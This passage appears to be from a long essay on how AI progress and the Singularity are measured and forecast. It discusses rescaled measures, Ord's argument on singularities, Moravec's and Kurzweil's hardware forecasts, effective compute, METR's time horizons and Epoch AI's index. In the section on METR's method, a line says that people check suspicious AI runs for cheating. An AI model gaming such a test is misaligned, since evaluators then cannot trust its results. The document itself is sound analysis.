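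Another approach is to ask what people want the number for. Grace notes that when progress slows on one measure, it is always accelerating on some other. Machine translation seemed to have slowed when people measured it by percentage accuracy, but going from 90% to 91% arguably makes a translator much more useful than going from 30% to 31%. For an intelligence explosion, she suggests that the interesting scale is probably the one that also measures the inputs. If the input to AI research is researcher-years, one could rate a machine by the number of researcher-years it replaces. This scale has a natural zero and unit, which is a big advantage over Elo, but it works less well if a machine has ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would have had.

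Measures of general AI ability are as ambiguous as measures of chess ability. Two popular ones are the time horizon of METR, an organization that tests AI systems, and the Capabilities Index of the research group Epoch AI. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system has a 50% chance of completing. The index combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, into one number. An online post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, shows the two graphs side by side. The index rises in a shallow straight line, which suggests steady improvement, while the time horizon grows exponentially.

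Both graphs can be right. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so the index behaved much like the logarithm of the horizon, as Elo is the logarithm of strength. If that relationship held throughout, a 50-point gain would mean ten doublings, which multiplies the horizon by 1,024.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) sets out METR's formula, in which a system's chance of success depends on the logarithm of its time horizon minus the logarithm of the task's length. This is the Elo rule from chess, with tasks in place of opponents. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the systems' time horizons against their release dates. The growth is therefore exponential when measured in minutes but linear when measured in the logarithm, which the formula uses to predict success.

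METR's graph measures the difficulty of tasks by the time they take humans, which gives it a real unit, minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as the graph's key idea, since the difficulty of tasks for AI otherwise has an arbitrary zero and unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But a unit for the length of tasks is not necessarily a unit for capability. In a series that doubles, each new step is as large as everything before it put together. The online post concludes that if capability is proportional to the time horizon, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all progress from the dawn of time to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone would claim.

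The index does not settle the matter either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical method for putting systems and benchmarks on a single numerical scale. The method needs no assumption about how capabilities change over time, but it does need assumptions about how scores relate to capability, and the post argues that these dictate the size of the index's steps. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but adds that other things people care about may not be linear in the index. The post says a future theory may do for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature, though nobody has such a theory yet.

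### Hutter's chess ceiling

The scales discussed so far give different shapes of growth, but none of them reaches infinity at a finite date. Hutter gives an example of one that does. A program with enough computing power could in principle play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end of the game, so chess ability has a ceiling, which Hutter sets at 1. If programs improve steadily, so that their ability I is t at time t, they reach the ceiling at t = 1 without an explosion. Scoring the same programs by 1/(1−I) keeps them in the same order, but the score at time t is then 1/(1−t), Walsh's hyperbolic curve, which goes to infinity at t = 1.

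Chess players already use something very close to this transformation, so it is less contrived than it looks. If I is a player's expected score against a fixed opponent, 1/(1−I) is exactly one more than the ratio of the player's strength to the opponent's. Expected scores of 0.91 and 0.99, for example, become about 11 and 101. The imaginary program with the steady Elo gains never reaches an expected score of 1, so its strength never becomes infinite, while Hutter's programs reach that maximum on schedule.

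Hutter thinks the mathematical singularity in this example probably involves no real intelligence explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at t + 0.001 is only slightly more intelligent than one at t. This intuition is sensible for chess, but it doesn't obviously carry over to everything else. Hutter notes that among agents near the top of the Legg–Hutter scale, a tiny advantage might decide which survives or gains power. He compares this to a split second deciding a race, though he admits the analogy is weak. Someone who cares about who wins may still reasonably prefer a scale that stretches out the differences near the top.

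Walsh's diminishing-returns argument against the Singularity has the same weakness. He points out that if each generation of machines improves by only half as much as the previous one did, a system can improve forever without getting beyond double its original intelligence. The generations score 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. But if each score I is replaced by 1/(2−I), the same generations score 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling every time. Walsh can object that this scale is unreasonable, but forecasters can make the same objection to any scale that turns their exponential growth into linear growth.

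Rescaling the time axis can also create or remove an explosion. In Solomonoff's argument, growth is hyperbolic in calendar time but exponential by the machines' own clocks, on which computing speed keeps doubling every two years forever. Hutter describes how this would seem to minds in a virtual world that speeds up uniformly. They would notice no change inside their world, but the world outside would seem to slow down and finally stop. Calendar time is the easy choice for forecasts because the people who read them live by it.

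### Ord's reply

Ord accepts most of the objection. He thinks measures of overall AI progress could easily be exponential on one fairly natural scale and linear on another, or show increasing returns on one and diminishing returns on another. But he argues that a mathematical singularity is much harder to remove by changing the scale.

Let A be a measure that goes to infinity at some date, and let B be its base-10 logarithm. If A is 1/(1−t), it reaches 10, 100 and 1,000 at t = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, while B reaches only 1, 2 and 3. B still passes every finite level before t = 1. For example, it passes 100 when t is within 10^−100 of 1. Taking the logarithm again gives a measure that grows even more slowly but still goes to infinity on the same date.

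Ord calls two measures *similar* when either one growing without bound implies that the other does too. If a system reaches a singularity on one measure, it reaches one on every similar measure, on the same date. To find when a system reaches infinity, one adds the time it needs for each successive gain, and there is a singularity if the total is finite. Switching to a similar measure relabels the levels, which changes the size of each gain but not the time it takes, so the total stays the same. Ord makes the argument using the rate at which a system improves at each level of capability. For a singularity, this rate has to rise with capability faster than a certain threshold, which is in the same place for every similar measure.

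He gets the same answer when he treats self-improvement as a series of separate rounds. A singularity then also requires the time per round to shrink towards zero fast enough, but that condition does not depend on how intelligence is measured.

The agreement does not extend to growth that is merely faster than exponential. Ord imagines a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this continues, the measure after t months is roughly e^(0.05t²), which eventually overtakes every exponential. Its logarithm, 0.05t², only quadruples between month 10 and month 20, and the logarithm's percentage growth rate keeps falling. The two measures are similar, and neither ever has a singularity, but someone who plots the first will report faster-than-exponential growth, while someone who plots the second will report slower-than-exponential growth.

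Nor does the reply cover measures that are not similar, as when one of them has a ceiling and the other doesn't. Ord's example is reliability. Engineers often measure the average time between failures, but they can also count the percentage of answers that a system gets right. Suppose a system answers one question a minute, and its accuracy rises by one percentage point a month:

| Month | Correct answers | Average time between failures |
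|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 9 | 99% | 100 minutes |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The time between failures has a singularity in month 10. The percentage simply gets to 100, which is hard to achieve but not paradoxical.

Ord describes this with a distinction from physics. A *coordinate singularity* comes from the way people measure something, while an *essential singularity* remains when the coordinates change. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing escapes, and another at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the first was an artefact of the coordinates and the second was not. The singularity in month 10 is a coordinate singularity. Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like a time between failures, so it too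 could go to infinity without infinite intelligence.

A measure can also be too narrow. If A tracks one domain and B tracks many, A might go to infinity while B stays finite. A's singularity would then mark only the date when machines had effectively solved that one domain.

### What a forecaster can still say

Ord's reply means that someone forecasting a singularity in the strict sense doesn't have to choose between Elo and strength, or between the time horizon and its logarithm, because either choice gives the same answer and the same date. They still have to decide whether to use a measure with a ceiling, and the proposed definitions of intelligence differ on this. The Legg–Hutter score can never exceed 1, so it cannot have a singularity. Chollet's efficiency, simplified to a fraction, has no ceiling, because the information a system needs could in theory shrink towards zero.

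The reply is much less help to everyone else. Kurzweil's forecasts rest on exponential growth, and an exponential becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A bigger problem is that hardly anyone expects a real quantity to reach infinity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that even one group of people who model growth to infinity treat the point where it gets there as the point where their model breaks down. Ord hopes that categories that are clear-cut at infinity will still be natural in a finite world, but concedes that this isn't guaranteed.

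Existing data cannot show whether two measures of machine intelligence are similar, because that depends on how they behave at levels no machine has reached. Over any finite stretch, relabelling the levels can turn any smoothly rising curve into any other. Ord adds that even with an agreed measure, a period of accelerating returns cannot confirm a singularity, and a period of slowing returns cannot rule one out, without strong assumptions about the form of the curve. The condition for a singularity concerns all future levels, and slow growth in one range can give way to much faster growth in another. He would count such measurements as limited evidence.

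Some statements need no numerical scale, however. The date on which a program first beats the world champion is the same whether one measures the program in Elo or in strength. So is the time programs took to get from good amateur to champion level. A sudden change of pace also shows up on any smooth scale. If progress on Epoch AI's index jumped overnight from 10 points a year to 30, progress on any other smooth scale would triple at that moment too, because both rates would refer to the same level of capability. The claim by Ho and colleagues that their method can detect rapid accelerations is therefore more convincing for sudden accelerations than for gradual ones, which could disappear on a different scale.

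A forecaster can describe an intelligence explosion by how much AI speeds up research. Ord points out that AI could make research dangerously fast without changing the shape of the curve. If research went ten times as fast, each year would bring the progress people would have made in a decade by themselves. This holds on every scale, because it is about the same machines arriving sooner. But checking it requires an estimate of when people would have built those machines without AI, and nobody can observe that once AI is doing much of the research.

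## Computing power as a stand-in for intelligence

Unlike intelligence, computing power has a unit, a natural zero and more than a century of records. Several of the best-known forecasts therefore measure hardware instead. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a human brain performs and how fast computing is getting cheaper, then calculates the year in which a machine of a chosen price matches that speed. This avoids the lack of a scale for intelligence, but it assumes that operations per second have something to do with intelligence.

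### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It is a part of the brain whose job is fairly clear, and robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

- The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
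- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The last step is the shakiest, because it assumes that brain tissue does as much computing as the same volume of retina. Scaling by number of neurons instead, using the same paper's counts of 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, would give a multiplier of only 1,000 and an estimate of 10^12 for the brain. Moravec chose volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

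Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each, so at chess the machine was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the match supported his estimate. The support is weak because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply. If Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, a third might have seemed just as plausible.

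To get a date, Moravec asked when hardware that met his target of 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of that target, but he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to do what any person can do. In 1990, he wrote, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS at the same price takes 26.6 doublings. If computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, as he thought it did in the 1980s, that takes 40 years, which gives a date of 2030. With the 12-month doubling that he saw in the late 1990s, the date is about 2017, and with the 24-month doubling of the postwar decades, it is 2043. Moravec's own answer was "before 2030".

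He had been making such forecasts since the 1970s, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, set out how they had changed.

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second for a brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, given the effort that weapons laboratories receive | In about 20 years |
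| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The date slipped by more than forty years, mostly because Moravec lowered the assumed price of the machine and only partly because he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1974 he found that transistors were getting a hundred times cheaper every decade. At that rate, raising the brain estimate from 10^12 to 10^14 delays the date by ten years, while cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 delays it by a little over thirty.

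### Kurzweil's formula

Kurzweil counted the brain's parts rather than comparing its work with a program's. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, took 100 billion neurons, gave each an average of 1,000 connections, and allowed each connection 200 calculations per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's, but they were estimating different things. Moravec estimated the computing power that efficient programs would need to do the same work as large groups of neurons. He admitted that his allowance of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron was probably too small to simulate a real one. By 2005 Kurzweil was using 10^16 for reproducing the brain's functions and up to 10^19 for simulating neurons in detail. Hutter lists three ways to make an estimate (counting neurons and synapses, scaling up simulations of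 tiny pieces of brain, and comparing speech-recognition programs with the auditory cortex) and finds that they consistently give between 10^15 and 10^16, although Moravec's estimate from the retina falls outside that range.

Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines spanning the twentieth century. His points curved upwards on a logarithmic axis because computing per dollar doubled faster over time: every three years early in the century, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by 2001.

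He explained this with a simple model. The power of computers is proportional to the knowledge of how to build them, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to the power of the computers already available. Those two assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then added that spending on computers also grows exponentially, so knowledge accumulates faster still and the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. The formula that he fitted to the data is:

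calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion, for 2000. Its result passes 2 × 10^16 late in 2023, which is the source of Kurzweil's date for a $1,000 brain. It passes 2 × 10^26, his figure for ten billion human brains together, in 2049.

From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil counted the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he put at no more than a hundredth of the price of conventional ones. By his own estimate, this choice makes a difference of about six years to his forecast. A "calculation" is therefore not a fixed unit, which is a separate problem from whether computing power can measure intelligence.

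### How far the date moves

Kurzweil argued that errors in estimating the brain's computing power hardly matter, since even a large one moves the date by only a few years. This is true under his formula. If the brain is ten times as powerful as he estimated, the year when $1,000 buys equivalent computing power moves from 2023 to 2026, and if it is a thousand times as powerful, to 2032. The shift is larger if computing gets cheaper more slowly than he assumed, as it has since he wrote.

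| Growth in computing per dollar | Delay if the brain estimate is 10 times higher | Delay if it is 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2001 formula | 3 years | 8.5 years |
| Doubling every 16 months (Kurzweil, 2024) | 4.4 years | 13 years |
| 1.5-fold a year (Genewein and colleagues) | 5.7 years | 17 years |

The forecast date changes little even when the estimate of the brain's computing power changes a lot, which is a strength of the method. Two forecasters whose estimates differ by a factor of 200 can still predict dates within a few years of each other if they extend much the same price curve to the same $1,000 target. The agreement between Moravec and Kurzweil, who both expected cheap computers with the brain's computing power in the 2020s, is therefore poor evidence that either of them measured the brain correctly.

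### The forecasts for 2029 and 2045

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 an AI would pass the Turing test, by which he means conversing in text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He kept that date in both *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He thinks a valid pass requires a human command of language and common sense. He has also made a stronger claim, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human ...".

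The hardware calculation cannot produce the 2029 date by itself, and Kurzweil called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient". In 2005 he expected a brain's worth of computing capacity to cost $1,000 by about 2020, and he allowed roughly another decade for the software. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, traces his reason for thinking a decade would be enough. He argued that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially, because brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of scans were growing about as fast, and working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never compared this growth with the growth of hardware or expressed it in years. The software part of the forecast therefore rests on an impression of rapid progress rather than on a formula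 like the one for hardware.

The 2045 date does come from hardware. According to AI Impacts, the 2005 argument runs like this:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second. The world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will add 10^26.
- Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each also come to 10^26. Kurzweil did not count this as the Singularity, because it was not yet a profound enough expansion of intelligence.
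- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26. Each year's new machines will then add 10^35, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and that is the Singularity.

AI Impacts questions why the threshold is a billion. The number might set an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened, but nothing in the argument shows why life would change greatly when machines outdo the whole human race a billionfold, yet not when they match it in the early 2030s. Any forecast based on exponential growth needs an arbitrary threshold like this one, because the growth itself doesn't provide one.

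The arithmetic has a further problem. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s requires computing per dollar to double about every five months, but Kurzweil's 2024 book gives the current doubling time as about sixteen months. At that pace the same growth takes 40 years, and the billionfold point arrives in the early 2070s. The 2005 calculation also had a more generous version, in which the machines of the early 2030s already add 10^29 a year. Starting from there, the billionfold point arrives in about 2060, still some 15 years after 2045.

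Kurzweil's 2024 book keeps the 2045 date but now predicts that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" by then, whereas the 2005 figure was a billion times all human intelligence. A reader's blog review, *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), reports that the new book also lowers the estimate of the brain's computing power, from 10^16 calculations per second in 2005 to 10^14, which matches Moravec's figure.

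The broad hardware forecast, that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper after the old way of shrinking transistors ran into trouble, has held up well. Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the 2024 book as in 2005, after inflation. But his 2001 formula implies growth of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, which is too high by a factor of twenty. He expected the doubling time to keep shrinking below a year, but it lengthened. Genewein and colleagues put the long-run improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year, which implies a gain of only about 1,500 times over those eighteen years. Part of the difference may come from the choice of machines, because Kurzweil plots the best price achieved at each date. The blog review notes that his last two points are Google chips that can only be rented, so he had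 to work out a price for them.

By Kurzweil's original estimate of 2 × 10^16 for the brain, $1,000 therefore did not buy a brain's worth of computing power in 2023. Even using the formula's full value for 2005 and multiplying it by 11,200 gives about 5 × 10^14, roughly a fortieth of what was needed. By the new estimate of 10^14, however, the same machine is already five times as powerful as a brain. There may be good neuroscientific reasons for the lower estimate, but it turns a missed forecast into an early success without any change in the hardware.

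### Which events go on the chart

Kurzweil bases his case on more than computers. Under his law of accelerating returns, each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better tools for the next, so the process speeds up. He applies this law to everything from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and on his charts the time between major steps shrinks from billions of years to a few years.

Such a chart depends on what counts as a major step. Hutter calls Kurzweil a master of producing exponential plots but says one has to be wary of data selection, a warning he credits to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Suppose a historian picks one great event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from a century ago and one from the last decade. The gaps between events shrink roughly tenfold each time, so history seems to converge on the present. A historian in 1900 who picked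 events the same way would have seen it converge on 1900. People remember recent events in more detail than remote ones, so they may well choose this way unintentionally.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled such milestones himself, read the pattern as the first half of an S-curve, with slower change to come. Kurzweil responded to the charge that he had picked events to suit himself by plotting fifteen lists of key events, most of them compiled by other people and institutions, and noting that the acceleration appears in all of them together. This addresses the charge against him, but not a bias that all fifteen compilers share, such as remembering the recent past better.

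Kurzweil's charts of particular technologies may also be selective. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, calls the book a wake-up call for readers who are not used to exponential change, but objects that Kurzweil seems to have cherry-picked his examples and left out the many technologies that did not follow his law. Such selection would do little to undermine the computing trend itself, because the price of a calculation is a matter of record. It would weaken the claim that the trend is an instance of a general law, which is Kurzweil's reason for expecting it to continue.

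### The fast-thinking dog

Even if the hardware arrives on time, speed alone may not produce human intelligence. Vinge warned in 1993 that running a dog's mind at very high speed might not produce any human insight. Walsh uses this point to argue against the Singularity, saying that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh grants that faster computers have helped AI by letting programs learn from more data in less time. But human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he doubts that a higher clock speed can replace them.

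Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, argues that greater speed can increase intelligence. Most IQ tests have a time limit, he says, so a faster mind would get a higher score. He also questions the assumption that a faster dog could not learn chess, since nobody has given a dog thousands of years of lessons and its brain is made of neural networks much like ours. He anticipates the objection that dogs lack the brain structures for language and similar abilities, and responds that some people function almost normally despite missing much of their brain. His last example is the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to transcribe speech in real time but could do it if it were fast enough.

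The 286 example supports Walsh's argument as much as Yampolskiy's. A slow processor with a working speech program would eventually get the words right, and more speed would make it useful, but more speed would not help without the program. Likewise, extra speed on a timed test helps only with questions the person could answer given enough time. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a dog's brain could learn chess at all, and Yampolskiy concedes that any answer is speculative until someone runs the experiment on an accurately simulated dog. He is also less favorable to pure speed than his reply suggests. He had written earlier that adding hardware can trivially improve almost any system but does not make it better at improving itself, which generally takes new algorithms.

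Hutter asks more precisely what is speeding up. If an agent and its surroundings speed up together, the interaction between them does not change. The more interesting cases are those in which only one of them speeds up.

| What speeds up | Effect on the agent's decisions | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the surroundings | Better informed but less reasoned, since more information arrives for each action | How much information the agent can process |
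| Only the agent | More reasoned but less informed, since there is more time to think about each observation | How much anyone can work out from limited information |

The second row describes a computer that thinks a million times faster than people while the world around it runs at its usual pace. Hutter expects it to make better decisions than before, so speed adds some intelligence. Extra thinking time improves the answers of many algorithms, although on realistic learning problems the improvement tends to level off short of the best possible decision. He also says that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without being faster, so speed doesn't explain those differences.

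The dog therefore does not refute the hardware method, but it does show what the method leaves out.

 The argument applies to a fixed mind that runs faster, whereas researchers have mostly used extra computing power to build different minds.

### What more computing power has bought

Moravec used the history of AI to argue that the field lacked sufficiently powerful hardware. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, held that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec replied with a list of what robots could see at each speed. With 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, with 10 MIPS it could track complex patches of grey, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but tight budgets kept AI researchers' machines at about 1 MIPS. He thought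 this explained thirty years of disappointment.

The success of neural networks later strongly supported his view. Kurzweil recalls that in 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early one-layer network called the Perceptron, told him that stacking many layers would overcome its weaknesses. Rosenblatt had not tried it, and for decades many-layered networks needed more computing power and data than anyone had. Between 1969 and 2016, the amount of computing a dollar could buy rose about 2.8 billion times, and many-layered networks began to work. In terms of Walsh's example, the extra computing power gave the dog a bigger brain and more lessons, rather than making the same dog think faster.

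Moravec's older figures for chess agree surprisingly well with the 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power that Thompson and colleagues found. In his figures, chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. That is a gain of about 1,900 points over seven tenfold increases, or about 270 points per increase. Neither figure completely isolates the effect of hardware, since programmers were also improving the software during those years.

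Those results mostly cover the period before the present generation of AI. For current systems, researchers fit "scaling laws", equations that predict a model's performance from the computing power used to train it. Genewein and colleagues describe these laws as highly predictive over a limited range, with rapid gains followed by a plateau, and note that simple versions sometimes break down. They also cite the International AI Safety Report, which found that performance on many benchmarks had recently accelerated before scores approached their maximum. Computing power is thus a better guide to progress than the dog example suggests, although a law that works for today's tests may not work for tasks that no model can yet do.

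### From brains to effective compute

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, kept Moravec and Kurzweil's comparison with biology but estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI system rather than to run one. A brain that performs 10^14 operations per second performs about 10^23 in thirty years, so even a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need that much computation for training. This lifetime total was one of Cotra's anchors, and the highest was the computation done over the whole of evolution. To turn these amounts into dates, the report combined them with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and improvements in algorithms.

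Effective compute uses the same three trends without the brain. Genewein and colleagues multiply their yearly growth rates:

| Trend | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold |
| Spending on computing hardware | 2.5-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3-fold |
| All three together | 11.25-fold, which they round down to 10 |

The first two factors multiply to 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs. The third measures how quickly researchers reduce the computation needed for a given result, such as matching AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network from 2012. Kurzweil's price curve is the smallest of the three factors, contributing a factor of about 58 over ten years to a total of ten billion.

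That total is much less certain than a price curve. A newer estimate puts the gain from algorithms at sixfold a year, and doubling one yearly factor multiplies the ten-year total by about a thousand. Spending cannot easily keep growing 2.5-fold a year either, since that would turn a $1 billion budget into $9.5 trillion in ten years. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider the case where only hardware and algorithms improve. They put that improvement at a conservative fourfold a year, which would still cut the cost of a $1 billion AI job to just under $1,000 in ten years. This forecast does not depend on a theory of intelligence, because it concerns the price of work that machines can already do.

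Forecasting new abilities is harder. Tenfold annual growth in effective compute produces only steady gains in capability if those gains need exponentially more compute, but it produces tenfold annual growth in capability if capability rises in proportion to compute. Genewein and colleagues think no definitive answer is possible, and the choice of scale adds to the difficulty, since the same gains at chess are linear in Elo and exponential in strength.

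Effective compute also lacks a threshold for human-level intelligence, whereas Kurzweil's method, despite its faults, specified how much hardware counted as human. Because effective compute grows tenfold a year, a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts a forecast by only three years, so old disputes about that estimate matter less. But effective compute measures better algorithms by how much hardware they save on tasks that older algorithms could also do. It therefore can't measure advances that let a system do what its predecessors could not have done with any amount of hardware, and those are the advances that a singularity forecast is about.

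## Test scores and task lengths as measures of progress

Many forecasters now extrapolate trends in what AI systems can do instead of trends in hardware. They use benchmark scores, but they can't derive a date from a score alone, because nobody knows how the world should change when a system goes from 60% to 70% on a set of programming problems. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index are both attempts to turn such results into a quantity that keeps rising and can be extrapolated.

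### Measuring tasks in human time

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives the reason: AI agents often seemed to have the knowledge and skill for single steps, but struggled to string many steps together. METR gets a system's time horizon as follows:

- It pays specialists in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task against the clock. A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, explains that they earn extra for speed or success. They fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run past eight hours.
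- The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and took an expert's value instead.
- The AI system attempts each task six times. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and people check suspicious runs for cheating.
- METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the chance of success is 50%.

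*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* gives the curve as:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, α reflects the system's ability, and β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to ½ makes the left side zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Those two points determine the whole curve. Each doubling of task length divides GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.76, so its chance of completing a task of four and a half hours is about 36%. The same curve reaches 99% only for tasks of about half a minute. METR publishes no 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks,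 and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

A 50% time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the system works on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The 50% is an average success rate across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

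### The trend and the longest tasks

In METR's first results, task lengths ranged from two seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, to 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. That is about ten and a half doublings in six years, or one roughly every seven months.

Growth has since become faster, but how much faster depends on the starting year and the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old tasks gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new version raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and random noise, and to a lesser extent to new testing software. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a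 year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success, and predicts that growth will slow once this training takes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

The test has become less reliable as systems have improved. In January 2026 it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. No task was longer than 30 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

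In November, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the main result is that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold a year, as fast as Genewein and colleagues expect effective compute to grow.

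Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of any one system's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and can double their 80% horizons.

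Even if the doubling time were constant, task difficulty would not necessarily rise at a steady rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* fitted a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

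METR needs one large set of tasks that every system attempts. Epoch AI instead combines results from many existing benchmarks, most of which only some systems have taken. The method of Ho and colleagues assumes that:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the capability of the system, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak systems from strong ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. Two systems that have never been scored on the same benchmark can get comparable capability values if a third system shares a benchmark with each of them, much as chess players who have never played each other can have comparable ratings.

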